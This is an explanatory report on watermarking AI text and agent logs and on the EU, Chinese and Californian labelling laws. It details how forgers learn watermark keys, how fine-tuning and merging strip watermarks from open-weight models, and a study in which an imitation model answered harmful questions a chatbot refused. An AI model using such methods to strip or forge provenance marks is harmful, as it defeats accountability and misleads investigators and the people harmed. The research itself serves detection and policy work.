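Forgery is a particular risk for behavioural watermarks because many parties handle an agent's log. A shopping agent's steps may be visible to a marketplace, several tool servers and the companies that carry the traffic. If the key always favours the same action in the same situation, those parties can gradually learn which actions it favours.

In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (October 2026), Rahaman, Gao and colleagues tested forgery using logs from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. They varied only what the key for each step depended on. The simulated forger saw 200 watermarked logs, then altered 50 unwatermarked ones to look like the owner's. The verifier either checked for one claimed owner or searched all 256 possible identifiers for a match, which is the harder test to pass.

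| What the key for each step depends on | Forgeries that passed as the claimed owner's | Forgeries that the open search attributed to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions, as in AgentMark | 17 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| The three preceding actions, as in SeqWM | 9 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| The meaning of recent observations | 41 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| The same, plus a fresh session number | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
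| The same, with session numbers the forger had already seen | 44 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

The first two rows imitate how AgentMark and SeqWM derive their keys, but the real schemes also differ in how they choose actions and test logs, so the figures don't measure those schemes directly. The forger was also unusually well informed, because the 200 logs included marked versions of the target tasks. The comparison is still convincing because only the key's inputs changed and the verifier accepted genuine logs at similar rates, 44 to 48 out of 50.

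AgentAnchor, the scheme in the fourth row, gives each run of the agent a new public session number. Software combines this number with the secret key and the general meaning of the last three observations to make a key for the current step. The step key splits the available actions into two groups, and the owner's identifier determines which group the software favours. Preferences that a forger learns in one session are useless in the next, because a new session number produces unrelated groups. The verifier recomputes the groups and compares the log's score with the scores from at least 999 wrong keys. If the evidence is weak, the verifier does not name an owner.

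Rahaman and colleagues prove that a forger who has seen only other sessions passes either test at most about once in a thousand attempts. Their experiments produced one false detection in 672 such decisions, where the proof allows an average of about 0.7. They report that they missed their target of zero.

The protection depends on whoever issues the session numbers. Each run needs a new number, and the verifier needs an independent record of it, perhaps from the marketplace that opened the session. The last row of the table shows what happens otherwise. The verifier also holds the secret key and could use it to fabricate evidence against any of the 256 owners, so AgentAnchor does not provide non-repudiation.

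At the steps that carried the mark, the software moved an average of about 38 per cent of the probability from some actions to others, and Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that the agents worked as well as before. A single run was often too short to identify its owner. The verifier named the right owner in 42 of 50 household tasks but only 13 of 30 simulated shopping tasks, although pooling five runs worked every time. The verifier could not attribute a log at all when someone had removed its session number.

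Replay is a separate danger, in which someone presents a genuine log as the record of a different event, without forging anything. In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, replayed logs tested positive 83 per cent of the time. The detector was right that the owner's agent had produced those actions, but the claim about when or why was false. If a copied log has a 44 per cent chance of leading to a wrong attribution, submitting three gives an 82 per cent chance that at least one will. AgentAnchor doesn't prevent replay by itself, but a verifier that checked session numbers against its own list would detect an old one.

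### When the detector finds nothing

Suppose the detector had found no watermark in the supplier's email. If it catches half of marked texts, a negative result roughly halves the odds that the model wrote the email, so an investigator who started at 50 per cent would drop to about 33 per cent. For the payment call, where even the best possible detector nearly always misses the watermark, a negative result would lower 50 per cent only to about 49 per cent.

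A watermark can be missing for many innocent reasons. The email may have been too short, or the supplier's software may have reworded it. The reseller may have used a model that predates watermarking. Anthropic warns that text without a detectable mark may still come from Claude. Another company's model may have written the email under a different key, so the investigator would have to ask every provider in turn, and each check adds a chance of a false match. If twenty providers each use a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 1 in 500 chance that at least one will falsely match an ordinary email.

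This limits one of the uses that *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking* proposes, in which a company refutes an accusation by showing that a text lacks its mark. The argument works only for long, unedited text from a system that marks everything it produces. Finding no mark in one short email is a weak defence, because the email could still have come from the company's agent, as well as from a bookkeeper who typed it or a fraudster using a model without a watermark.

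## What happens when anyone can run the model?

Anyone who wants a model without a watermark can download one. Hosted services apply their watermarks in the sampling step, which they run on their own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses the software that runs it, and most software picks tokens with ordinary random numbers, without adding a watermark.

A user may avoid the watermark without meaning to. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that the program used to run a model may leave watermarking off by default or not include it. Shipping the watermarking code with the model wouldn't help much, because everyone who downloaded it would also have the key and could forge the watermark.

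Suppose the reseller moves the furniture firm's agent from the hosted model to an open-weight one on the firm's own server. The agent's emails lose their watermark, and the model company has no record of the session because no prompt or tool call reaches it. So the watermark is missing in the same case where the investigator has no provider logs to use instead.

Researchers have therefore tried to put the watermark in the weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's probabilities. Any software that ran the model would then produce watermarked text. Such a watermark could identify the model but not the deployment. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that a developer generally releases one fixed model, so every downloader gets the same watermark.

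### Training a model to imitate a watermark

Gu and colleagues trained a model to produce watermarked text on its own. In one method, the model learns to match the probabilities of a watermarked copy. In the other, it trains on 640,000 passages written by the watermarked copy. They tested both methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with green lists, Aaronson's rule and the fixed list of random numbers that Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed.

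The results depended on how many earlier tokens the watermark used as its seed. These are the scores of the median 200-token passage under the first method, expressed as the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high.

| Watermark | Ordinary sampling-step version | Imitation in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, one earlier token | 4 in a billion billion | 7 in a billion |
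| Green list, two earlier tokens | 9 in a billion billion | 1 in 10 |
| Aaronson's rule, two earlier tokens | practically zero | 2 in a trillion |
| Aaronson's rule, four earlier tokens | practically zero | 4 in 10 |

A likely reason is that the model has to memorise what the key does in every context. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a green list seeded by one earlier token has 32,000 versions, and one seeded by two has about a billion. Five times as much training improved the two-token result only from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 80. But short seeds repeat often, and repetition makes a watermark visible in the text. So the watermarks that are easiest to put in the weights also change the writing most.

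Putting the watermark in the weights has one clear advantage over a distortion-free watermark in the sampling step, which vanishes at a temperature of 0. A watermark in the weights changes which token is most likely, so in these tests it became easier to detect as the temperature fell.

Further training on ordinary text removed this watermark, so Gu and colleagues suggested using it for chat models that users were unlikely to retrain. They also found that one model could learn another's watermark. In one test, a Llama 2 chatbot refused every question in a harmful set, but a model trained to imitate its watermark answered 71 per cent of them. The chatbot's watermark was strong enough in the median harmful answer that chance would produce it about once in 500 tries. Gu and colleagues concluded that people should use watermarks to detect AI text but not to blame a particular model for it.

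### A proof, and its conditions

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the weights directly. A model's last layer gives every token a raw score, and the scheme adds a fixed random amount, called a bias, to each one. The biases are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε, and the list of them is the key. If "order" gets +0.5 and "reply" gets −0.5, odds of 90 to 10 in favor of "order" in the purchasing agent's email become about 96 to 4, in every email the model writes. The detector adds up the biases of the distinct tokens in a text. They tend to cancel out in ordinary text, but the positive ones outweigh the negative ones in watermarked text.

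The proof treats the biases as the coordinates of a point, with one coordinate for each of the n tokens in the vocabulary. Adding the watermark moves the point a distance of about ε√n in a random direction. An attacker has to move it most of the way back, but knows only its current position. With so many dimensions, a step in a random direction makes little progress towards the original position. The attacker therefore has to move the point farther than the watermark did, by a factor that grows nearly as fast as √n. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that factor is a little under 60, ignoring constants, and a change that large ruins the model.

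The result holds under these conditions:

- The attacker can't tell where the original lies. Given the watermarked model, the attacker's best guess about the original biases is a normal distribution centred on the watermarked ones, with the same spread in every direction.
- Quality depends on the straight-line distance from the original biases. A model far from the original counts as bad even if it writes well.
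- For detection from text, the attacker changes only the biases in the last layer.
- The text has enough different tokens, and at a fixed share of them the model was choosing among many options of similar probability.

Christ and colleagues limit what the attacker may know because of the impossibility theorem by Zhang and colleagues. They accept that nobody can stop an attacker who knows enough about good writing to train a separate model. But their condition also excludes an attacker who knows the original biases, and for most real models everyone knows them. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer, so the scheme has to add them, and the original values are all zero.

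The assumption that the attacker changes only the last layer leaves out further training of the whole model, the change that did the most damage to Gu and colleagues' watermark. Christ and colleagues argue that someone who removed the watermark by changing other weights could use the result to work out a change to the biases alone, but they leave a formal proof to future work. The condition on the text excludes the payment call because it has only one standard form.

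Their experiments used OPT models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. When ε was at least 0.5, the detector caught at least 80 per cent of the smaller model's responses that had 20 or more different tokens. Random changes twice the size of the watermark reduced the larger model's quality score to zero, while the detector still caught at least half of its responses. The formal guarantee is weaker at practical sizes. With ε at 0.3, it guarantees nothing for texts with fewer than about 125 different tokens, and most of the 300-token responses had fewer than 100.

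### What survives ordinary use

People who download a model often change it for reasons unrelated to watermarks. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Merging combines the weights of two models, and fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen text. In 2025 Gloaguen and colleagues applied all four to watermarked versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The watermarks they tested included GaussMark, which adds random noise to existing weights and so needs no extra biases. The table shows the share of 200-token texts that the detectors caught at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

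| Change to the model | Imitated green list | Random biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98–99% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 98–100% | not tested | 91–97% |
| Even merge with the unwatermarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 500 steps | 75% | 67% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
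| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so it could be off by ten points, but the pattern is clear. Quantisation and pruning are meant to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Fine-tuning on ordinary text trains the model to write like unwatermarked text. The detectors ran on general text, and after the maths training the watermark was weaker on maths than elsewhere. If the reseller fine-tuned an open-weight model on invoices, the watermark would probably fade fastest in emails about invoices.

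More training on watermarked text makes the watermark last longer. With GPT-2, a much smaller model, Gloaguen and colleagues increased the training text from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent was about 60 per cent instead of 47. They doubted this would be enough, or affordable for large models.

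Training can help a watermark survive merging. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to carry a green-list watermark while simulating merges. At every training step, they blended the model with the unwatermarked original in random proportions and adjusted the model so that the blend was still watermarked. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, this raised detection after merging by an average of 25 percentage points and by up to 51, and the model wrote as well as one trained with the standard imitation method. Merging two fine-tuned versions of the model also restored some of the watermark that each had lost. These results matter because merging is common, with more than 40,000 merged models available on Hugging Face.

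Fine-tuning remains the main problem. In the same tests, it cut detection from about 98 per cent to 15–25 per cent on the subject covered by the extra training, and to 28–40 per cent on other subjects.

*OpenStamp* (August 2026) builds the watermark into the layer that turns the model's internal state into token scores. Its developers report that it withstands paraphrasing and fine-tuning better than earlier schemes, but leave detection with statistical guarantees to future work. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested OpenStamp in November on two 7-billion-parameter models. Detection stayed between 85.6 and 94.8 per cent after they quantised the models or removed 30 per cent of the weights. After 500 steps of a light form of fine-tuning, it fell to 28.8 per cent for one model and 11.6 per cent for the other.

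The test produced no false positives in 500 unwatermarked texts per model, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. Screening payments might require a rate of one in a million, which is thousands of times lower. The detector also has to score each text against both the original model and the watermarked one, so in practice only the developer could run it.

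Some methods identify the model without marking its outputs. A developer can train a model to give a set reply to a secret phrase, then send the phrase to a suspect system. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the model, merging it with others or filtering the system's replies can weaken this kind of fingerprint. A developer can also hide a signature in the model's weights and check the weights for it later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes one that takes a tenth of a second to compute and remained readable after fine-tuning. An investigator with access to the furniture firm's server could use such a signature to establish which company's model was installed there, but not whether that model, the manager or a fraudster had written the email.

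### How much does a user give up?

When Gu and colleagues did their work in 2023, anyone who left a hosted service had to accept a much worse model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7 and the largest version of Llama 2 39.9 on a composite score in which the era's best result is 100.

The best open-weight models are now months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on 3 December and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows every day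 until a better open model appears.

Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Such models would matter little to someone deciding whether to leave a hosted service, because that person gives up only what the service sells.

Other measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, in which case Raschka's figure makes open models look closer than they are.

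Even ten months would hardly matter for most of the actions in this dispute, though, because paying a timber invoice doesn't take the best model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work, including back-office automation. Price is one reason. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists Moonshot's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half those of Claude Opus 5.5. Since the weights are public, other companies can host the model too, and whoever hosts it decides whether to add a watermark. A reseller could move its customers off a watermarked service to save money, without considering the watermark.

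Attackers don't need the best model either. In a November 2026 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. It attributed the falling cost of these attacks to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

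Open models can also do more demanding work. A 29 October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

The agency's phrase covers two kinds of attacker, and a watermark would affect them very differently. Someone who buys resold access is still using a hosted model, so the output will carry any text watermark the company applies. If an investigator finds the watermark, the company can search its logs for the account, although that account may be stolen or belong to the illegal reseller. Someone who runs an open model leaves no watermark, log or account.

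### The users who stay and the users who leave

One view is that watermarking policy only has to work for ordinary users, because most people use hosted services, don't retrain models and have no reason to hide. Gu and colleagues' proposal for chat models and Zhang and colleagues' defence of weak watermarks both rest on this idea. A watermark that identifies most AI text is useful to a school or a social network even if a few determined people avoid it.

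The opposing view is that accountability matters most for the people who will leave watermarked services. Gloaguen and colleagues warned in early 2025 that if open models kept improving, as they since have, malicious users could get around any watermarked service by switching to an open model.

Much of the disagreement is about where the harm occurs. Suppose 900,000 agents run on watermarked services and 100,000 on unwatermarked open models. If one agent in a thousand causes harm in both groups, 90 per cent of the incidents involve a watermarked service. But if people with bad intentions prefer open models, so that one in twenty agents on those models causes harm, the watermarked services have 900 incidents and the open models have 5,000. The watermark then covers only 15 per cent of incidents. Nobody has published the real proportions, but the NCSC's report shows that some attackers have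 already switched to open models.

The case for a watermark that covers most users but not all is stronger for labelling content than for assigning blame. When an ordinary user's agent makes a mistake, the operator's admission and the provider's logs usually make a watermark unnecessary. A watermark would help most when there are no logs and the operator denies everything, as with an attacker running an open model.

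Watermarks in the weights could narrow the gap a little. They would cover people who run an open model as released or only quantise it, which may be a large group, but not a company that fine-tunes the model for its own business or anyone who picks a model released without a watermark. Open-source developers can't control what happens to the weights after release, whatever the law requires of them, so further checks would have to come from the parties an agent deals with. A bank, for instance, could refuse payment instructions that an agent hasn't signed.

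## What do the laws require, and do they reach an agent's actions?

Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text in 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act. Two duties in Article 50 of the Act are relevant to agents, and both have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50(1) requires providers of systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial.

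Under the Act, the "provider" is whoever puts a system on the market under its own name. For the furniture firm's purchasing agent, that is the reseller, although the reseller may rely on a watermark that the model company adds. The firm is a "deployer" because it operates the agent. If the firm had built the agent itself and used it under its own name, it would also have been the provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission reads the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

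Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add marks. This grace period did not cover Article 50(1). Nobody has to mark output from before these deadlines. An email written in the spring, or by an older system in October, could lawfully go unmarked, so a missing mark is no evidence of who or what wrote it.

### Which of an agent's outputs need a mark?

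The marking duty is meant to help people distinguish artificial content from human content, so the Commission exempts output that people aren't supposed to see or act on. This excludes most of what an agent does, including its reasoning, web requests and browser actions. Source code, scripts and configuration files are also exempt, even though they are text, and the comments inside a program may be too. The duty also doesn't cover messages that pass only between machines, or single words, labels and other very short strings.

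| Output of the purchasing agent | Does it need a mark? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before it acts | No | Intermediate step |
| Edited payment script | No | Source code |
| Payment call to the bank | No | Passes between machines |
| Email to the timber supplier | Only if long enough | Text for a person to read |
| Closing message to the manager | Only if long enough | Text for a person to read |

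"Long enough" means more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, for companies that follow the EU's code of practice. An email of 150 tokens would need no mark, so the agent could lawfully have taken all three of its actions without leaving a watermark. The threshold seems to apply to each text separately. If so, an agent could send a hundred such emails without having to mark any of them.

Exempting payments matters less than it might seem, because a payment call nearly always takes one standard form. That leaves almost no room for a distortion-free watermark, so a duty to add one would have been impossible to meet. The case for exempting code is weaker. Watermarks in short working programs are faint, but a long program written from scratch could carry one, and the Commission has exempted those programs too.

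A narrower exemption covers some business text that people do read. It applies only if the output is strictly technical, reaches a limited and pre-defined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and is not meant to leave the company. The agent's internal maintenance notes might qualify, but its email to the supplier would not.

The Commission also exempts light processing of somebody else's text, such as correcting grammar, minor polishing and translation. Summaries need a mark, and so does rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning. Companies may mark more than the law requires. Anthropic, for example, watermarks Claude's translations because Claude chooses every word in them. If the supplier's bookkeeper wrote a reply in Polish and had Claude translate it, the English version could test positive even though the Guidelines don't require a mark.

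The European Commission's advice also limits what a mark may reveal. According to the Commission, the duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator when marking content. A multi-bit watermark that carried an account number would go against that advice. A provider could perhaps argue that a code for the furniture firm's deployment identifies a company and not a person, but Article 50 gives the provider no reason to add such a code.

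### Agents that must say whom they act for

Article 50(1) comes closer to accountability. As the Commission reads it, an agent that manages correspondence, negotiates contracts or makes purchases must disclose that it is an AI and name the person it is acting for. The Commission's reasons include the delegation of authority and accountability for the consequences.

The duty to name the principal is legally weak because it comes from the Guidelines. The article requires only that people be informed they are interacting with an AI system, so a provider that did not name the principal could argue in court that the Act contains no such rule.

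The disclosure has to be perceptible, such as an AI label at the top of an email. A watermark or metadata that the reader can't see is not enough by itself, nor is a notice in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant". The reseller can't know in advance everyone the agent will write to, so it must design and instruct the agent to identify itself as an AI whenever the agent is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. That includes someone acting for a company, such as the supplier's bookkeeper. The agent should also tell the manager that it is an AI at key steps, such as when asking for authorisation or reporting back.

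This duty also has gaps. It doesn't apply where it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI, as when professional developers use a coding assistant. It doesn't cover calls between machines that never reach a person, so the bank's interface would receive the payment without any disclosure. And if the manager properly reviewed the agent's draft and sent it personally, the email would count as coming from the manager, so a long email could need an invisible watermark but no visible label.

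A truthful line naming the furniture firm would be more useful to the supplier than a zero-bit watermark, which is the same for every customer of the model. But the fraudster who might have answered the agent's email with new bank details could write the same line. The Commission suggests making the disclosure verifiable where feasible, for instance with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets, but doesn't require it.

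### Open-source systems and bare models

The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50. A company that releases a complete open-source chatbot has the same duties under that article as one that sells a chatbot. The exemption for components matters more, because a model released without a system around it is a component, and its developer has no duty to mark anything. The Commission only encourages such developers to build marking into the model.

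The duty begins when somebody turns the model into a system. If the reseller moved the furniture firm's agent from a hosted model to an open-weight one, the reseller would have to add a watermark in its own sampling software or pay somebody else to do it. In law, this closes the gap between hosted and open models, but in practice it leaves the job to a large number of small companies, many of which may never have thought about watermarks. Attackers who run open models are already breaking other laws, so a marking rule is unlikely to deter them.

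### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out most of what this means in practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and convince the authorities that its own methods comply.

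Shortly before the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) compared five ways to identify AI-generated text: watermarks, marks in the text's structure, metadata, logs, and detectors that need no mark. The Code combines several of them.

Most content needs both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Metadata can hold more information but is easy to lose. OpenAI warns that it can disappear when people upload a file, change its format or take a screenshot. Free-form text is a bare string of characters with nowhere to put metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text inside a container such as a PDF or Word document needs both. The Code's glossary counts HTML files as containers, so somebody could argue that an email sent in HTML needs signed metadata too.

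For free-form text, the law firm Freshfields reads the Code as requiring a watermark only above 200 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that watermarks will be less reliable in text of moderate length than in very long text. They call for low error rates but set no maximum. They also list paraphrasing and repeated translation among the ordinary changes that marks should survive, again as far as is technically feasible. That qualification weakens the requirement considerably, because current text watermarks cope badly with both changes.

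The first draft of the Code required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields, but the final version makes logging optional. A company that does keep logs for this purpose must limit them to the system's output, let deployers and users control what the logs store and for how long, and delete them once they have served their purpose. The Code creates no general commitment to retain prompts, and logs alone don't satisfy it. These rules reasonably protect privacy, but they also mean that the Code requires watermarks for long text and leaves logs optional, even though logs are stronger evidence. A log of outputs could match the supplier's email exactly, whereas a watermark gives only a probability.

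Providers must offer detection for free, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if their detector is expensive to run. Any provider may restrict its text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need. Bontcheva and colleagues list regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups, among others, as such experts. Their list does not include banks or a timber supplier with a missing payment, but if the supplier reported a fraud, the police could have the email tested.

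Anyone who gets a result can ask for it to be digitally signed, with a timestamp and a hash of the text. That would prevent later disputes about which email was tested or what the result was, but people would still have to trust the provider's key and its test.

Signatories must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard way of sending a text to the right detector, add a public signpost to the content showing which detector to use, run a shared service, or do something equivalent. With a signpost, an investigator wouldn't have to try every provider's detector, but it's hard to see how a short email could hold both a signpost and a watermark.

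### What the companies have done

By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed at least one part of the Code. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the part on marking. The list does not include Amazon, xAI or Moonshot, the maker of the leading open-weight model. It is also not evidence that any signatory has done what it promised.

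The best-documented case is Anthropic, which marks text from all of its Claude 5 models and several older ones, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The watermark applies worldwide because the company had no lasting way to confine it to Europe. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but code carries less of it than prose does because substituting a different token often breaks a program. Arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments, can still carry it.

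Anthropic acknowledges that, when a text tests positive, Claude may only have proofread, translated, summarised or converted somebody else's work, and that someone may have changed the text afterwards. It also states that the watermark does not affect who owns an output or who is legally responsible for it.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, was to reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU within weeks, and software developers who pay for direct access can turn it on anywhere for selected models (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

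| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the company's own products | Marked worldwide | Marked for eligible users in the EU |
| Text from developers' products | Marked for supported models | Unmarked unless the developer turns marking on |
| Who can test a text | Eligible organisations, and businesses that must check their own output | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Does the mark identify a user? | No | No |

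The second row matters most for agents that a reseller sells under its own name. If the reseller used a supported Claude model, the agent's emails would carry a watermark even if the reseller did nothing, while with an OpenAI model they would carry one only if the reseller had switched it on. The Act allows both arrangements and places the duty on the reseller in either case.

In OpenAI's own tests, with a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector caught about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 per cent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there is less choice of words. Once a quarter of the words had changed, it caught 17 per cent. Those rates could suffice for a single dispute over a long, unedited text, but not for screening emails in bulk. OpenAI cites false positives among its reasons for keeping the detector off the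 public web.

Google was already watermarking most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video when Information Age reported on the new rules in August. On 7 October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public platform that checks for marks from Google's AI and from industry partners' tools. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the platform bars bulk queries and that finding no marks can't prove a person made the file. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes the platform as a detector for images and videos.

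Anthropic and OpenAI have made a similar split between public and expert access. Anthropic's public checker reads the signed credentials on files, and OpenAI's public tools cover images and audio. Anyone can therefore check a suspicious picture in seconds, but only approved experts can check a suspicious email, which is what a purchasing agent produces.

### Fines, and who can complain

National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The EU's AI Office enforces the rules mainly when one company provides both the model and the system built on it. It would therefore supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise the reseller's agent, which runs on another company's model.

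The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a reseller with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. Authorities have had little time to enforce the duty, which has covered older systems for only a few days. Before December, they could have examined only newly launched systems.

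Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority. If the purchasing agent had written to the supplier without disclosing that it was an AI, the supplier could report the reseller, and the authority could fine the reseller. The fine would not go to the supplier, and the authority would not have to find out why the payment went astray.

### China and California

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and require more information in the mark. They require a label that people can perceive and a hidden one in the file's metadata, which must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. They also forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, so framing somebody with a false mark is a breach.

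In one situation, Chinese law requires a record linking an output to a customer, which is close to what the investigator needs. If a user asks for content without the visible label, the provider can agree as long as its terms make the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep, for at least six months, an ordinary log of who received the content.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, from providers with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment set it to apply from 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Each file must contain a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free public detector, which must not reveal personal information about the user.

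| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is text covered? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main hidden mark | Watermark, plus signed metadata where possible | Metadata | Hidden disclosure in the content |
| Information the mark must hold | That the content is artificial | Provider and content number | Provider, system, time and unique identifier |
| Is code that an agent writes covered? | No | Not specifically | No |

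A unique identifier is more useful for tracing than a zero-bit watermark, because a provider that kept the right records could match the identifier to a session. California requires a unique identifier in an AI-generated picture of a garden chair, but requires nothing for the instructions an agent sends to buy the chair's timber.

Another California law is more relevant to agents, although it doesn't cover marks. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under a rule like that, neither the reseller nor the furniture firm could blame the agent as if it were a third party. They could still dispute which of them caused the loss, but they would need evidence of what happened.

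### The logs that the law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These logs record the systems' actions, which Article 50(2) does not cover.

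Those duties don't apply yet, because the amending law that created the grace period for watermarks also postponed them. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

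Even then, providers will mostly decide what the logs contain. Article 12 lists minimum entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must record each period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not require logs to record who authorised an action or to be kept in tamper-evident storage.

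Paying a supplier is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act would normally not require logs for an agent that only pays suppliers. From December 2027, a firm that used one agent to sort job applications and another to pay invoices would have to keep the first agent's logs for six months, but the Act would let it delete the second agent's logs immediately.

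## What can signatures, logs and agent identities prove that watermarks cannot?

The AI Act may let the furniture firm delete its payment agent's log, but the firm, the reseller and the bank could still agree to keep better evidence. Most of it would rely on digital signatures. A signature is sent alongside the message, so it doesn't depend on how much choice the model had in writing it. It can cover every payment call the agent makes, while even the best distortion-free watermark would miss nearly all of them. Forging a common type of signature without the key would take roughly 2¹²⁸ operations, more than any computer could finish.

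But a signature exists only if the sender makes one. Watermarks are meant for text whose maker has said nothing about where it came from. The bank can require a signature, because it can refuse any payment request that lacks one it recognises. The timber supplier can't do the same, because almost everything people read arrives unsigned, mostly for innocent reasons, and a supplier who ignored all unsigned text would soon lose its customers.

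Email is a partial exception. Many mail services sign outgoing messages for the sender's domain, so the supplier's copy of the agent's email may carry proof that it left the furniture firm's mail system. The signature doesn't show whether the agent or a bookkeeper wrote the email, and it is lost when somebody pastes the text into another document.

### A signed request to the bank

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how an agent can identify itself to a website or a bank.

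1. The company behind the agent publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent's software signs chosen parts of each request with a private key and includes the address.
3. The bank's server fetches the public keys from that address and checks the signature.

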